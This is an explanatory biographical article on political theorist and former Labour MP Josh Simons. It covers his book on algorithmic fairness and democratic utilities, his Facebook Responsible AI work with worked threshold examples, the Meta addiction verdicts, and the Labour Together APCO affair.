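# Josh Simons: political theorist, Facebook researcher and former Labour MP for Makerfield

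## What did Josh Simons study, and what did his doctoral work argue?

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour MP. He wrote a Harvard doctorate on the politics of machine learning while working part-time at Facebook, directed the think tank Labour Together from 2022 to 2024, and then represented Makerfield, in Greater Manchester, in the House of Commons. TheyWorkForYou, a public database on Parliament, lists him as an MP from 5 July 2024 to 18 May 2026 and as a junior minister from September 2025 to February 2026 (*Josh Simons*). According to the Institute for Government, he gave up the seat so that Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, could stand for it. Facebook posts later named Simons as the new head of policy at Downing Street, which Full Fact reported was wrong in *Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head* (2026).

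### Cambridge, Westminster and Harvard

Simons took a starred double first in politics at Cambridge. He went on to work as a policy adviser in the office of Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, and as a researcher at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank. *Joshua Simons*, a 2019 fellowship biography from New America, describes his Labour role as advising on technology and security. Simons has said that he left Corbyn's office over antisemitism. Novara Media calls that account false in *When Will the Guardian Admit Its Part in the Labour Together Scandal?* and reports that he left after a demotion for suspected leaking.

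Simons went to Harvard as a Kennedy Scholar, on a scheme that pays for British graduates to study there. These Islands' *Joshua Simons*, an early biography, describes a thesis on why the impact of technology on work has mattered for politics, and work with the philosopher Michael Sandel on the ethics of work. By 2019 he had turned to the politics of machine learning. New America, a Washington think tank, made him an India-U.S. Fellow that year, and his biography there describes this research and lists his work for Facebook. For the fellowship he planned two case studies of how software that allocates welfare and credit in India could unintentionally discriminate against the scheduled castes, the groups that the caste system long treated as untouchable.

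Simons held posts at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics during and after his doctorate. As a student he was a Graduate Fellow there, according to his page at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet, where he also held a fellowship. Both fellowships had ended by the last year of his doctorate, when CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, listed him as a former fellow of each. By April 2022 he had returned as Postdoctoral Fellow in Technology and Democracy, jointly at the Safra Center and the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. While a student, he also co-led the Safra Center's project on Political Economy and Justice, where he worked with the political theorist Danielle Allen and helped to edit a collection of essays. BookPath's *Simons Josh*, a bookseller's author page, lists the resulting volume, *A Political Economy of Justice*.

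Allen's idea of political equality became central to Simons's dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (2021). In the abstract, Simons asks what a commitment to democracy should mean for how we govern technology, whereas much writing on the subject asks what technology is doing to democracy. He also connects the debate about algorithmic fairness, or whether automated decisions treat different groups of people fairly, with the usually separate debate about how to regulate Facebook and Google. Princeton University Press published the book of the same title in 2023. Its table of contents keeps these two halves, with fairness, discrimination and political equality first, followed by the power of Facebook and Google and what to do about it.

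### What machine learning is

Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict outcomes in new cases. A developer at a bank might start with records of old loans, some repaid and some not. She chooses the outcome to predict and the facts about each borrower that the software may use. The software then adjusts the weight it gives each fact until its predictions match the actual outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, usually a probability. The bank decides separately how to use the score, including where to set the cut-off.

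In a passage quoted by Klikauer (2025) in *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*, Simons sees two promises in such software for institutions that make decisions in bulk: efficiency, because it is fast, and fairness, because it applies the same rule to everyone. His standard illustration of why the same rule may still be unfair comes from online advertising. In *Utilities for Democracy*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Simons and Ghosh (2020) describe a simple model called p(click), which predicts the probability that a user will click on an advert. It learns from records of who clicked on what. If women have tended to click on adverts for lower-paid jobs than men have, the model predicts that they will continue to, and the system shows them those adverts. This can happen without any engineer or advertiser asking for women to be treated differently.

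A small difference in behaviour can lead a system to show men and women entirely different adverts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that women have clicked on 4% of the adverts they saw for a lower-paid job and 3% of those for a better-paid one, and that men have done the reverse. A system with one space to fill, and only gender to tell users apart, will show every woman the first advert and every man the second. The next batch of data will then contain hardly any women who saw the better-paid job, so the model will have little chance to learn that some of them would have clicked.

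Deleting gender from the data does not solve this, because many other facts about a person correlate with gender. Simons and Ghosh go further and write that powerful algorithms "always" replicate the inequality in their data. This fits a model whose only goal is accurate prediction, but it is too strong as a general rule. In *A More Equal Future?* (2022), a later paper based on the book, Simons and Eli Frankel, then a Harvard undergraduate, describe a counterexample, a model that deliberately uses gender to narrow the gap in job adverts.

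### Why design choices favour some people over others

Simons calls prediction political because a company that can build its advertising model either way decides who gains when it chooses how to build it. This is true even if the company has no bad motives and the model makes no errors, because a perfectly accurate prediction of who will click on an ad still sends women towards lower pay.

The book's main example from government is the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Simons takes from the work of the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. Boston Review (2024) describes how the office screens reports that a child may be at risk. A call screener enters the details, and a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool returns a score. A case that scores above one threshold becomes a "mandatory screen-in", while one that scores below a lower threshold is screened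 out by default. Staff can override the tool, but the office documents and reviews each override.

Somebody had to set those thresholds, decide what the tool should count as harm, and choose which records it should learn from. Lowering a threshold means finding more of the children who are in danger but also investigating more homes where no child is. The office can use statistics to predict the effects of each choice, but not to decide how many needless investigations are justified to find one child in time.

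Simons also finds reason for hope in this, because machine learning brings into the open disagreements about values that institutions had been able to leave vague. A caseworker who relies on her judgement never has to write down how she weighs a false alarm against a missed child, but the designers of a model must express that trade-off as a number. However, he warns that this reasoning appears in technical and quantitative terms, under what he calls a "veil of scientific authority", so the people it affects may find it no easier to challenge than before.

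The disputes over Facebook and Google are about speech. Simons and Ghosh cite studies in which Facebook's methods for defining and detecting hate speech disproportionately demoted posts by African Americans, and they note conservatives' complaint that its misinformation rules do the same to their posts. They also recall a post by Donald Trump during the 2020 protests in Minneapolis, which Twitter hid for glorifying violence and Facebook left alone. They object that Facebook could decide the matter by itself for everyone, and would object even if they agreed with its decision.

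### Political equality and the AI Equality Act

Because every design favours somebody, Simons needs a standard for judging which design is right. He thinks discrimination law cannot supply one, because it rests on two principles that conflict in machine learning. Anti-classification holds that traits such as race and gender are irrelevant to a decision, so nobody may use them. Anti-subordination holds that the law should break down the entrenched power of some groups over others. A shop sign that bans Black customers violates both principles. A literacy test for a job is harder to judge, because under anti-classification what matters is whether the employer is using literacy as a cover for race, while under anti-subordination it is the effect of the test.

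In the job-advert case, the two principles require opposite things. Simons and Frankel imagine a company that wants to stop its system from steering women to worse-paid work. Its engineers find that the best method is to give the model information about gender, but its lawyers say US law forbids this. Anti-classification therefore rules out an honest attempt to reduce inequality, but not the original p(click), which makes inequality worse without using gender as an input. Simons and Frankel believe that US courts have let anti-classification displace its rival over the past half century, and that this has happened less in Britain.

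In Simons's theory, political equality is meant to settle such conflicts. It is the standing of citizens as equals who govern their common life together, and it gives a reason to put anti-subordination first only where an inequality threatens that standing. Simons and Frankel say a baker who refuses to make a cake for a gay wedding may do a serious wrong, but does not obviously keep anyone out of public life. They treat housing and jobs differently, and imagine a city where worse job adverts lead to lower pay and poorer access to healthcare, which then lead to lower turnout, less time for politics and local decisions that go against the people affected. This chain is plausible but hypothetical, and a regulator would need evidence for each link.

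The theory differs from ordinary equality law in two ways. An institution's duties depend on what it controls, not on whether it is public or private, so a mortgage lender or a platform that carries housing adverts has greater duties than a website that recommends sofas. The theory also has no fixed list of relevant groups. Simons and Frankel suggest geography as a neglected case, since people from poor neighbourhoods face connected barriers in schooling, health and credit.

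The book turns this into a proposed statute, the AI Equality Act. It would oblige institutions that use predictive tools to show that they have made reasonable efforts not to compound social inequality and, in some contexts, to reduce it. Simons and Frankel describe how such "positive equality duties" would work:

- An organisation would assess the effects of a system on different groups before using it, compare alternative designs, and address the disparities it found.
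- Where good evidence showed that using a trait such as gender would reduce inequality, the law would presume that doing so was not discrimination.
- Large lenders and technology companies might have to file these assessments with a regulator, either an existing one or a new AI Platform Agency. A small start-up might only have to complete one a year and keep it.

The closest precedent is Britain's Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to give "due regard" to advancing equality of opportunity. The new duties would go well beyond that and would also apply to private companies, but they would not give engineers a figure for how large a gap in job adverts is too large. Simons leaves that to continuing public argument and holds that political equality is "political all the way down". This is consistent with his theory, since a fixed formula would take the decision away from citizens.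 It also means that a great deal depends on the regulator and on how "reasonable" is interpreted.

### Facebook and Google as democratic utilities

Simons turns to the law of public utilities to address the complaint that Facebook and Google decide alone how public debate works. An equality duty does not address that complaint, because it deals with how a system affects different groups.

Simons and Ghosh return to an American idea of the public utility that covers more than water, railways and electricity, and more than the natural monopolies to which economists usually limit the term. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court let Illinois regulate the rates that grain warehouses charged, because such businesses were "affected with a public interest". Reformers of the early twentieth century built on the case, and by 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted radio, flood prevention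 and public health among the utilities. On this view, the test is whether a private power shapes the basic terms of citizens' common life. Simons and Ghosh think the systems that rank news and search results easily meet this test, so their argument does not require proof that Facebook or Google is a natural monopoly.

They also want competition law, including a presumption against mergers by dominant platforms, but they treat it as a complement because many of the worries about these companies concern discrimination, privacy and control over debate, which a more competitive market might not fix. Their proposed utilities would have four obligations. The companies would have to respect public values such as equal access and non-discrimination, which would force a redesign of p(click). They would have to explain the principles behind their main algorithms to citizens and give regulators the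 data to check those explanations. They would have to put a firewall between their advertising business and their governance of public debate, as newspapers separate advertising from editorial decisions. Finally, they would have to experiment with governing their own systems democratically.

The last obligation is the most unusual, and it explains why the book calls these companies democratic utilities. A democratic utility is a company that controls infrastructure of public debate and should be regulated with citizens taking part. According to Boston Review, Simons thinks ordinary utility regulation is inadequate for such companies because giving state-appointed regulators control over the exchange of ideas would itself threaten political equality. Simons and Ghosh propose citizen juries, which would help design the algorithms that moderate speech and could consider larger questions such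 as political advertising. They also propose monthly "mini-publics", meetings on an agenda agreed by regulators and executives. They leave open whether a jury's verdict would bind the company. If juries could only advise, the company would still make the final decision.

Simons was a visiting researcher in Facebook's Responsible AI team when he co-wrote the paper, and he disclosed it there.

### What reviewers made of the argument

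According to the publisher's description, the book won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers, and the library journal *Choice* named it among its academic titles of the year. In the most searching review, published in Boston Review, the reviewer admired the book and accepted its central claim that machine learning is political, but thought Simons had not applied that claim to human beings.

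The objection concerns Simons's discussion of the screening tool in Allegheny County. To show what the tool might displace, he imagines a caseworker who has empathy, knows the context and has studied the history of racism in American welfare. The reviewer counters with the research of Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar who argues that the child-welfare system inflicts "benevolent terror" on poor families, with caseworkers who side with the police and search homes without a warrant. Had Simons imagined one of those caseworkers, he might have seen some benefit in limiting her discretion. He partly answers the objection elsewhere in the book, where he writes that democratic governance could use such tools "to empower experienced staff and promote social equality", and that the public must argue about what an institution is for before it can judge how the institution decides. But as the reviewer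 points out, he drops the first idea when he discusses Allegheny.

The proposed remedy may have the same gap. Boston Review describes the AI Equality Act as placing duties on institutions that use predictive tools, so a welfare office that relied only on human judgement would seem to escape them, however unjust that judgement was. The version in Simons and Frankel is less open to this objection because it places the duties on agencies and companies "in defined sectors and contexts" and would have them examine their decision-making systems as a whole.

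The reviewer also disputes Simons's claim that machine learning raises the stakes of decisions by increasing their speed and scale. Deciding whether to investigate a family was always a grave matter, and the reviewer thinks the software only reveals this. Simons can reply that half of his own argument is that machine learning brings hidden choices to light. The reviewer still seems right that the stakes did not rise in Allegheny, where the tool scores reports that would have reached the office anyway. The objection is weaker against Facebook, because no human editor ever chose an order of stories for each of more than two billion people, so the algorithm can't be revealing the stakes of an older practice.

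Both Boston Review and Klikauer, who writes from the Marxist left, doubt that regulation can do what Simons asks of it. Klikauer finds the utility proposal sensible but typical of liberals who expect to fix capitalism by regulating it, and he thinks the book never fully develops the political theory of machine learning it announces. Boston Review argues that companies that profit from the present arrangement would stand in the way of citizens' assemblies and firewalls, and that Simons says little about how to overcome their opposition.

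Stone's *The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning for the Here and Now* (2025), a review article for the *European Journal of Political Theory*, compares Simons's book with *Political Theory of the Digital Age* by the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse. Risse covers a wide range of questions about AI and tries to update liberal-egalitarian thought for the digital age. Simons keeps to ranking and automated decisions, and works from their technical, legal and economic details. Stone values both books but prefers Simons's approach for anyone who wants political philosophy to guide how technology enters common life. This preference concerns method and doesn't settle whether an AI Equality Act or a citizen jury at Facebook would work.

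## What did he do at Facebook?

During his doctorate, Simons worked part-time at Facebook as a visiting research scientist in the Responsible AI team, whose work included fairness. The Berkman Klein Center describes his job as improving how the company made difficult decisions about designing and deploying machine learning. According to CRASSH, he helped to implement "processes and frameworks" for building such systems responsibly. Both descriptions suggest that he advised teams on how to make decisions rather than building the systems himself.

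The usual dates for the post are 2018 to 2022, but sources disagree about when he left. Simons disclosed it as a current post in the August 2020 Brookings paper that proposed regulating Facebook as a utility. A few weeks later, the Columbia Journalism Review article *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities?”* called him "a former policy adviser at Facebook". The disclosure is better evidence because Simons was describing his own job, in a paper whose readers had good reason to want to know about it. The article also introduces his co-author, Dipayan Ghosh, as a former Facebook adviser, so the writer may have given both men the same description. A paper from March 2021 also lists Facebook as Simons's affiliation. Whether he stayed until 2022 is less certain, since City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP* puts his time at the company at three years.

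### "Fairness On The Ground"

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the kind of work the team did. It describes how one team tried to apply research on algorithmic fairness to the working systems of a large technology company. The paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically, so no single idea in it can be credited to Simons.

Researchers had by then proposed many statistical definitions of fairness, but companies had put few of them into practice. The fixes companies did adopt mostly made their systems more accurate. For example, after researchers found that IBM's software for classifying faces by gender did badly on dark-skinned women, IBM trained a new version on more representative data. Fixes like this make nobody worse off, but Bakalar and colleagues wanted a method for harder cases, where reducing one kind of error means accepting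 more of another.

They look for unfairness at three levels:

- **Product:** whether the goals of the product are fair, and how it should balance the interests of different people.
- **Policy:** whether the rules that put those goals into practice are fair, such as a social network's definition of bullying.
- **Implementation:** whether people and models apply the rules correctly, and do so for every group.

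A company can use the distinction to work out who has to act. If a bullying policy overlooks the kind of abuse that one group receives, even a perfectly accurate model will enforce a bad rule. Engineers can't fix that by retraining the model, so the people who wrote the policy have to change it. An unfair product may need different goals, which only its leaders can set.

Statistics can answer questions about implementation, such as whether a system makes the trade-off its designers intended, but not the question of which trade-off is right. Bakalar and colleagues therefore want a company to list the harms and benefits for each group, choose openly between them, and only then measure whether the system does what the company chose. Simons makes a similar argument about the thresholds in Allegheny County.

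### Why the same rule can miss more cancers in men

Bakalar and colleagues explain their method with an invented example. A doctor has to decide which patients should have chemotherapy, knowing only how likely each is to have cancer. She could treat someone who is healthy (a false positive) or leave a cancer untreated (a false negative). After taking advice, she judges a missed cancer to be 4 times as bad as needless treatment.

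Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having cancer. The expected harm of treating is 1 − *p*, the chance that the treatment is needless. The expected harm of not treating is 4*p*. Treatment is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. More generally, if a false negative is *c* times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

The doctor's patients fall into four categories of risk:

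| Risk of cancer | Women with cancer | Women without | Men with cancer | Men without | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | No |
| 16% | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | No |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Under the 20% rule she misses 2 of the women's 9 cancers, or 22%, and 3 of the men's 7, or 43%. Many researchers define fairness as equal error rates, and on that definition the rule is unfair to men.

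Bakalar and colleagues defend it because closing the gap would leave at least one group worse off and help nobody in the other. The doctor could also treat the men in the 16% category. She would find 2 more cancers, which count as 8 on her scale, but would give 10 healthy men chemotherapy. Or she could stop treating the women in the 25% category. Then 2 more women with cancer would go untreated, raising the women's rate of missed cancers to 44%, almost exactly the men's. Sparing 6 healthy women chemotherapy would not make up for that on her scale, and no man would be better off.

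The argument is convincing if the risk categories are as good for men as for women. But suppose the test's developers had studied mostly women, so the test sorted men poorly. More of the men's cancers would then end up in the low-risk categories, and the doctor would miss them even though she used the same rule for both sexes. Men would need a better test, and comparing thresholds would not show this. Bakalar and colleagues list poor data among the causes of unfair models, but a large gap in error rates may be a useful warning even where equal rates would be the wrong goal.

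They do not want equal thresholds in every case. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, missing a case would be worse for them, so their threshold should be lower. If missing a case were six times as bad as treating a woman unnecessarily, for instance, the threshold would be about 14%, and the doctor would also treat women in the 16% category. She would miss only 11% of women's cancers but still miss 43% of men's. The gap would be wider, but each group would get the treatment best for it.

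A designer might also choose different thresholds for social reasons. Bakalar and colleagues mention criminal justice, where a wrong prediction may do more harm to people from groups that the system later punishes more harshly for having been in prison. Their approach would allow designers to correct inequality deliberately, which Simons defends in his book, but they don't argue for doing so. They ask only that someone make the choice openly, at the product or policy level.

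### How to find the priorities of an existing system

Few real systems begin with an explicit choice about how much worse one kind of error is than another, so the team also worked backwards from a system's thresholds to the choice they imply. If people at the threshold have a probability *p* of having the condition, the threshold implies that a missed case is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as needless treatment. Suppose a hospital treats women from the risk category in which 25% have cancer upwards, and men from the category in which 16% do. This implies that a missed cancer is 3 times as bad as needless treatment for a woman and about 5 times as bad for a man. The hospital may have intended this difference or may have overestimated men's risk, but either way it has a specific difference to explain.

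Bakalar and colleagues then consider a system that removes bullying posts from a social network. A model scores each post, and the system automatically removes those above a cut-off. The team estimates what share of the posts scoring close to the cut-off really are bullying. Suppose that share is 90% for one group of users and 70% for another. The system is then removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence, which is a problem unless the company has decided that errors matter differently for the two groups.

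Error rates would be a poor guide here, partly because they depend on easy cases. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a low rate of wrongful removals no matter how the system treats its borderline posts. Users could also exploit a rule that required equal rates of missed bullying across groups. They could flood the site with obvious abuse that the model was sure to catch, which would lower their group's rate and force the company to be more lenient with their other posts.

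The model learns what bullying is from human labellers, who may be biased themselves. To check them, the team asks an expert in the policy to judge a sample of the same posts. It then uses signal detection theory, a model from psychology. In this model, a labeller weighs the evidence that a post is bullying and labels it as bullying if the evidence passes her personal threshold. Her two error rates are enough to estimate that threshold and how well she can tell bullying from harmless posts. The team combines these estimates with the share of posts that really are bullying to calculate her implied cost ratio.

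This can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in error rates. Suppose that labellers wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless posts and miss 15.9% of bullying posts in both of two groups, but that bullying makes up 10% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's. By the paper's formula, the labellers treat a missed case as about twice as bad as a wrongful flag in the first group and about four times as bad in the second, so they are stricter with the group that bullies less.

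### What the method could not do

Bakalar and colleagues use hypothetical numbers rather than figures from Facebook's live systems, and they leave the lessons of introducing such processes inside a large organisation to future work. The paper therefore shows how the team reasoned, but gives no evidence that any Facebook product became fairer.

They acknowledge other limits. Platforms rarely collect data on race, religion or sexual orientation, so the team could not run its analyses for some groups. Guessing these traits would introduce many more errors. The test for labellers does not show whether someone who makes many mistakes is careless about a particular group or is facing posts that are hard to judge. The method also deals with yes-or-no decisions, while many products combine several interacting models, and checking each one separately may miss a problem they create together.

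In March 2021, the month of the paper, the journalist Karen Hao argued more broadly in MIT Technology Review that the Responsible AI team's focus on bias left Facebook's larger problems untouched. She said the company's pursuit of engagement (the clicks, comments and shares that keep people on a site) continued to spread misinformation. The paper's three levels help explain how this could happen. Whether a news feed should pursue engagement is a product question, but the team's measurements deal with implementation. A company could use them to make its moderation treat every group alike and still run a feed that promotes whatever provokes a reaction.

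The fairness work still had value, because wrongful removals harm the people whose posts disappear. But a visiting researcher could not change the product's goals, and neither could the team without the support of the company's leaders. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

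### His claims about child safety and the verdicts against Meta

Simons made a similar complaint in March 2026, when he told the BBC's Newscast podcast that he had left because the company was not following his team's recommendations. City AM quotes him as saying that Facebook's leaders "weren't serious" about addictive harms, and that engagement and revenue mattered more to them. In his view, a company that builds AI to maximise clicks, likes and shares is "designing AI to addict people". The Observer reported the same month that he said he had repeatedly warned the company's leaders about the risks of addiction for children.

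This is Simons's own account, given several years after he left. *Fairness On The Ground* does not discuss children or addiction, and his biographies from the time describe his work only in general terms. Nothing in the paper or the biographies contradicts his account of giving such warnings, but they do not confirm it.

He was commenting on a Los Angeles trial in which, City AM reports, he had "testified". The report does not make clear whether he appeared before the jury or gave a deposition, which is sworn evidence that lawyers take before a trial. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. According to ABC News' *Meta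 appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

The verdict supports Simons's view that the design of these products can harm children, but it does not establish what he told Meta's leaders or how they responded. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge refused Meta and Google a new trial in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. Google said YouTube would appeal too.

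A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury also found against Meta, but on consumer protection grounds. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience, as University of Sydney's *meta and google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) explains. It set a penalty of $375 million, which Meta said it would appeal. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to protect its youngest users and pay a further $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

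Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a federal trial in California before the jury reached a verdict. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists product changes including a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. These are decisions at what the Facebook paper calls the product level. In October Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial over its effects on mental health (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

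Another New Mexico case was closer to the subject of Hao's article. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September a jury found Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, about hate speech and misinformation as well as data privacy. A judge then ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

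## What did he do at Labour Together, and how did it lead to his resignation as a minister?

Simons has said he returned to Labour politics because Keir Starmer promised to "tear out the poison" of antisemitism. In October 2022 he became director of Labour Together, which then had one member of staff.

John Clarke, a former director of the socially conservative group Blue Labour, set up Labour Together in June 2015, according to *What does Labour Together want?*, Eaton's New Statesman profile from May 2024. Jon Cruddas, a Labour MP and co-founder, wanted it to produce new ideas and hold a divided party together. Morgan McSweeney, who took over in 2017, had the more specific aim of winning the leadership back from the left after Jeremy Corbyn. The strategy he drew up succeeded when Starmer became leader in April 2020. McSweeney then joined Starmer's team and later became his chief of staff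 in Downing Street.

### A think tank that wanted Labour in power

Unlike most British think tanks, Labour Together was not a charity, so it was freer to engage in party politics. Simons presented this as an advantage. "We want Labour in power," he told Eaton, adding that the group would declare its donations and do political work that others could not. By spring 2024 it had 34 staff and had raised £1.74 million in 12 months, up from £165,000 the year before. Its donors included Gary Lubner, the former head of the Autoglass group, and the philanthropist Trevor Chinn.

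Labour Together spent much of the money on staff in the offices of nine shadow cabinet ministers, including Rachel Reeves, David Lammy and Yvette Cooper. It spent more than £445,000 backing six future cabinet ministers before the 2024 election, according to Sharife and Geoghegan's article *McSweeney’s think tank paid PR firm to investigate journalists* in the newsletter Democracy for Sale.

The group also published Reeves's plan for the economy, a paper on Lammy's foreign policy and another on migration. It commissioned polls too, including a YouGov survey of 12,000 people, which it used to argue that fewer people opposed housebuilding than politicians assumed. In 2023 it advised Labour to target "Stevenage woman", its name for a type of Conservative voter. ZNetwork reports that the group wanted Labour to drop nationalisation to win her over.

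Civil Service World's *The new wonkocracy* described Labour Together as "arguably the most influential" of the progressive think tanks. Jacobin's *The Big-Money Scheme Behind Labour Together* (2024) presented the group as a way for businessmen to shape Labour's policies for the benefit of the very rich. Simons replied to such complaints that politics needs talent and "talent costs money". The seconded staff are good evidence that Labour Together had access to Starmer's team, but they do not show that its donors decided policy. Cruddas, who had stepped down as a director in January 2023, criticised the group for tying itself to one leader and losing the open debate it was founded to encourage.

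### What it published on AI

Labour Together had a director of technology policy, Kirsty Innes, and published on AI in Simons's time. *AI-pocalypse?*, by Middleton and Innes, responded to the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They thought Sunak worried too much about existential risk and too little about what technology was already doing to working families.

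In their polling, 46% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 11% were more excited than concerned. Misinformation worried 82%, job losses 73% and monitoring at work 72%. Existential risk came fourth. Voters were much more positive about particular uses of AI, with 69% supporting its use to help hospitals predict admissions and manage beds. But only 39% trusted central and local government with their data.

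Middleton and Innes wanted a public dialogue instead of a closed-door meeting of leaders and companies, which fits Simons's view that citizens should govern technology. They did not propose an AI Equality Act or treat platforms as utilities. A later Labour Together paper was more specific, calling for a ban on "nudification" tools, which make pornographic images of real people, and for fines on web companies that fail to take reasonable steps against harmful deepfakes. The Christian Institute's *Labour think tank backs ban on AI ‘nudification’ software* reports that Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, said Labour would consider it.

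### The undeclared donations and the theory of a hack

Between 2017 and 2020, before Simons arrived, Labour Together failed to declare about £730,000 in donations on time, which it blamed on "human error". The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance, fined it in 2021, as Rutherford notes in *What is Labour Together?* (2023). Middle East Eye puts the fine at £14,250.

On 12 November 2023 the Sunday Times published an investigation by Gabriel Pogrund and Harry Yorke, who had worked with the South African investigative journalist Paul Holden. According to Sharife and Geoghegan, its central accusation was that McSweeney had deliberately kept the donors secret so that a well-funded operation to take over the party would look like a modest grassroots project.

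Labour Together then hired APCO Worldwide, an American public relations firm, to find out where the story had come from. Sharife and Geoghegan reported a fee of at least £30,000, and later reports gave the figure as £36,000. Tom Harper, a former Sunday Times journalist, led the work.

In his *Letter from Josh Simons MP to Prime Minister* (2026), Simons writes that he wanted to know how confidential material had got out, and whether it came from a hack like the one the Electoral Commission had publicly confirmed. He was especially worried that a book Holden was writing would play down antisemitism in Corbyn's Labour Party during an election campaign.

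In its first memo, from December 2023, APCO said that someone at the Electoral Commission or Labour Together might have leaked the information, or that hackers might have stolen it from the Commission. Sharife and Geoghegan, who saw the memo, say APCO offered no evidence of a hack.

### What APCO wrote about the journalists

APCO's papers went beyond the question of a hack. They named Pogrund, Yorke, Henry Dyer of the Guardian and a journalist at Declassified UK, among others, as "significant persons of interest". A second memo, dated 29 December, dealt with Shadow World Investigations, the outlet Holden ran with Andrew Feinstein, a Corbyn supporter. In it, APCO said Holden blurred journalism with activism and described his outlet's funding from George Soros's Open Society Foundations as a "significant leverage point".

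The Sunday Times found that the 58-page main report contained "deeply personal and false claims" about its two reporters (Carroll, 2026, *Keir Starmer Allies Funded Smear Campaign Against Journalists*). The report covered Pogrund's faith, relationships and upbringing, according to BBC reporting cited in The Week's *Labour Together's 'smear campaign' against journalists*. APCO also suggested that his earlier journalism, particularly on the royal family, might have served Russian interests (Mace Magazine, *Labour-linked PA firm to be probed by Cabinet Office*).

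Simons says he neither expected nor welcomed the material on Pogrund and had it removed at once. It is less clear who saw the material before it was removed. Alex Burghart, a Conservative frontbencher, later told MPs that the report had reached "key members of the Labour party". Labour sources say the version shown to Starmer's aides was heavily redacted.

### The complaint to the National Cyber Security Centre

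The best evidence of what Simons himself did comes from emails that Holden obtained by asking Labour Together for the personal data it held on him. Geoghegan and Sharife published extracts in May 2026 in *Starmer's inner circle knew about APCO's Labour Together investigation*. In one email, sent before a proposed meeting in January 2024, Simons told McSweeney and Paul Ovenden, another Starmer aide, that Harper would soon deliver "his report on Paul Holden". Labour figures confirmed a meeting took place. They said the two aides approved of the report but did not commission it, and that Starmer did not know about it.

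Harper advised Simons to report a hack to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. He suggested that Simons stress Labour Together's closeness to the party and describe the hack as a hostile state's attempt to interfere before an election, writing that this "should focus their minds."

Simons told the centre he believed hackers had taken sensitive personal information from the Electoral Commission. He described Holden as part of a far-left network that spread pro-Russian propaganda, and said the press coverage was part of a co-ordinated effort to discredit Starmer. He also forwarded the complaint to a journalist at the Guardian.

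The centre declined to investigate, the Sunday Times reported. Simons has said that its staff met Labour Together and thanked it for filing the case. These accounts are compatible, since an agency may welcome a report without accepting its contents. In 2026 Labour Together commissioned a review, assisted by cybersecurity experts, that found "reasonable evidence" of a leak, not a hack, at the organisation. That undermines the theory, but doesn't prove that Simons disbelieved it in early 2024. Labour figures told Geoghegan and Sharife that McSweeney and Ovenden had taken him at his word.

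### The disclosures of February 2026

Sharife and Geoghegan made APCO's work public on 5 February 2026, when Simons was an MP and a minister in two departments. According to Consortium News' *Labour Think Tank Paid to Probe Declassified Journalist* (2026), he called the claims "nonsense" and said APCO's task was to look into a suspected illegal hack, which had nothing to do with journalists at British newspapers.

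Ten days later the Sunday Times published details of the report on its own staff, and Starmer asked civil servants to establish the facts. Simons said the report had shocked him and that APCO had "gone beyond" what he had asked for (Markson, *Cabinet Office minister resigns*, 2026). On 20 February the Guardian reported on the emails to the cyber centre. Dyer, whom APCO had listed as a person of interest, was one of the two Guardian reporters on that story.

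Holden said the revelations showed how afraid Labour Together was of scrutiny. After seeing the emails, he called the investigation "deeply invasive" and said it had extended to his family. The National Union of Journalists told LBC that the reports raised serious questions about political interference. The newsletter writer brokenbottleboy complained in *Before Labour Together tried to smear Sunday Times journalists* that the Times and Sunday Times played down the targeting of left-wing journalists.

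Alison Phillips, a former newspaper editor who had become Labour Together's chief executive three months earlier, said she was "horrified". In *MESSAGE FROM CEO ALISON PHILLIPS FOLLOWING RECENT MEDIA REPORTS* (2026), she promised to help any appropriate inquiry.

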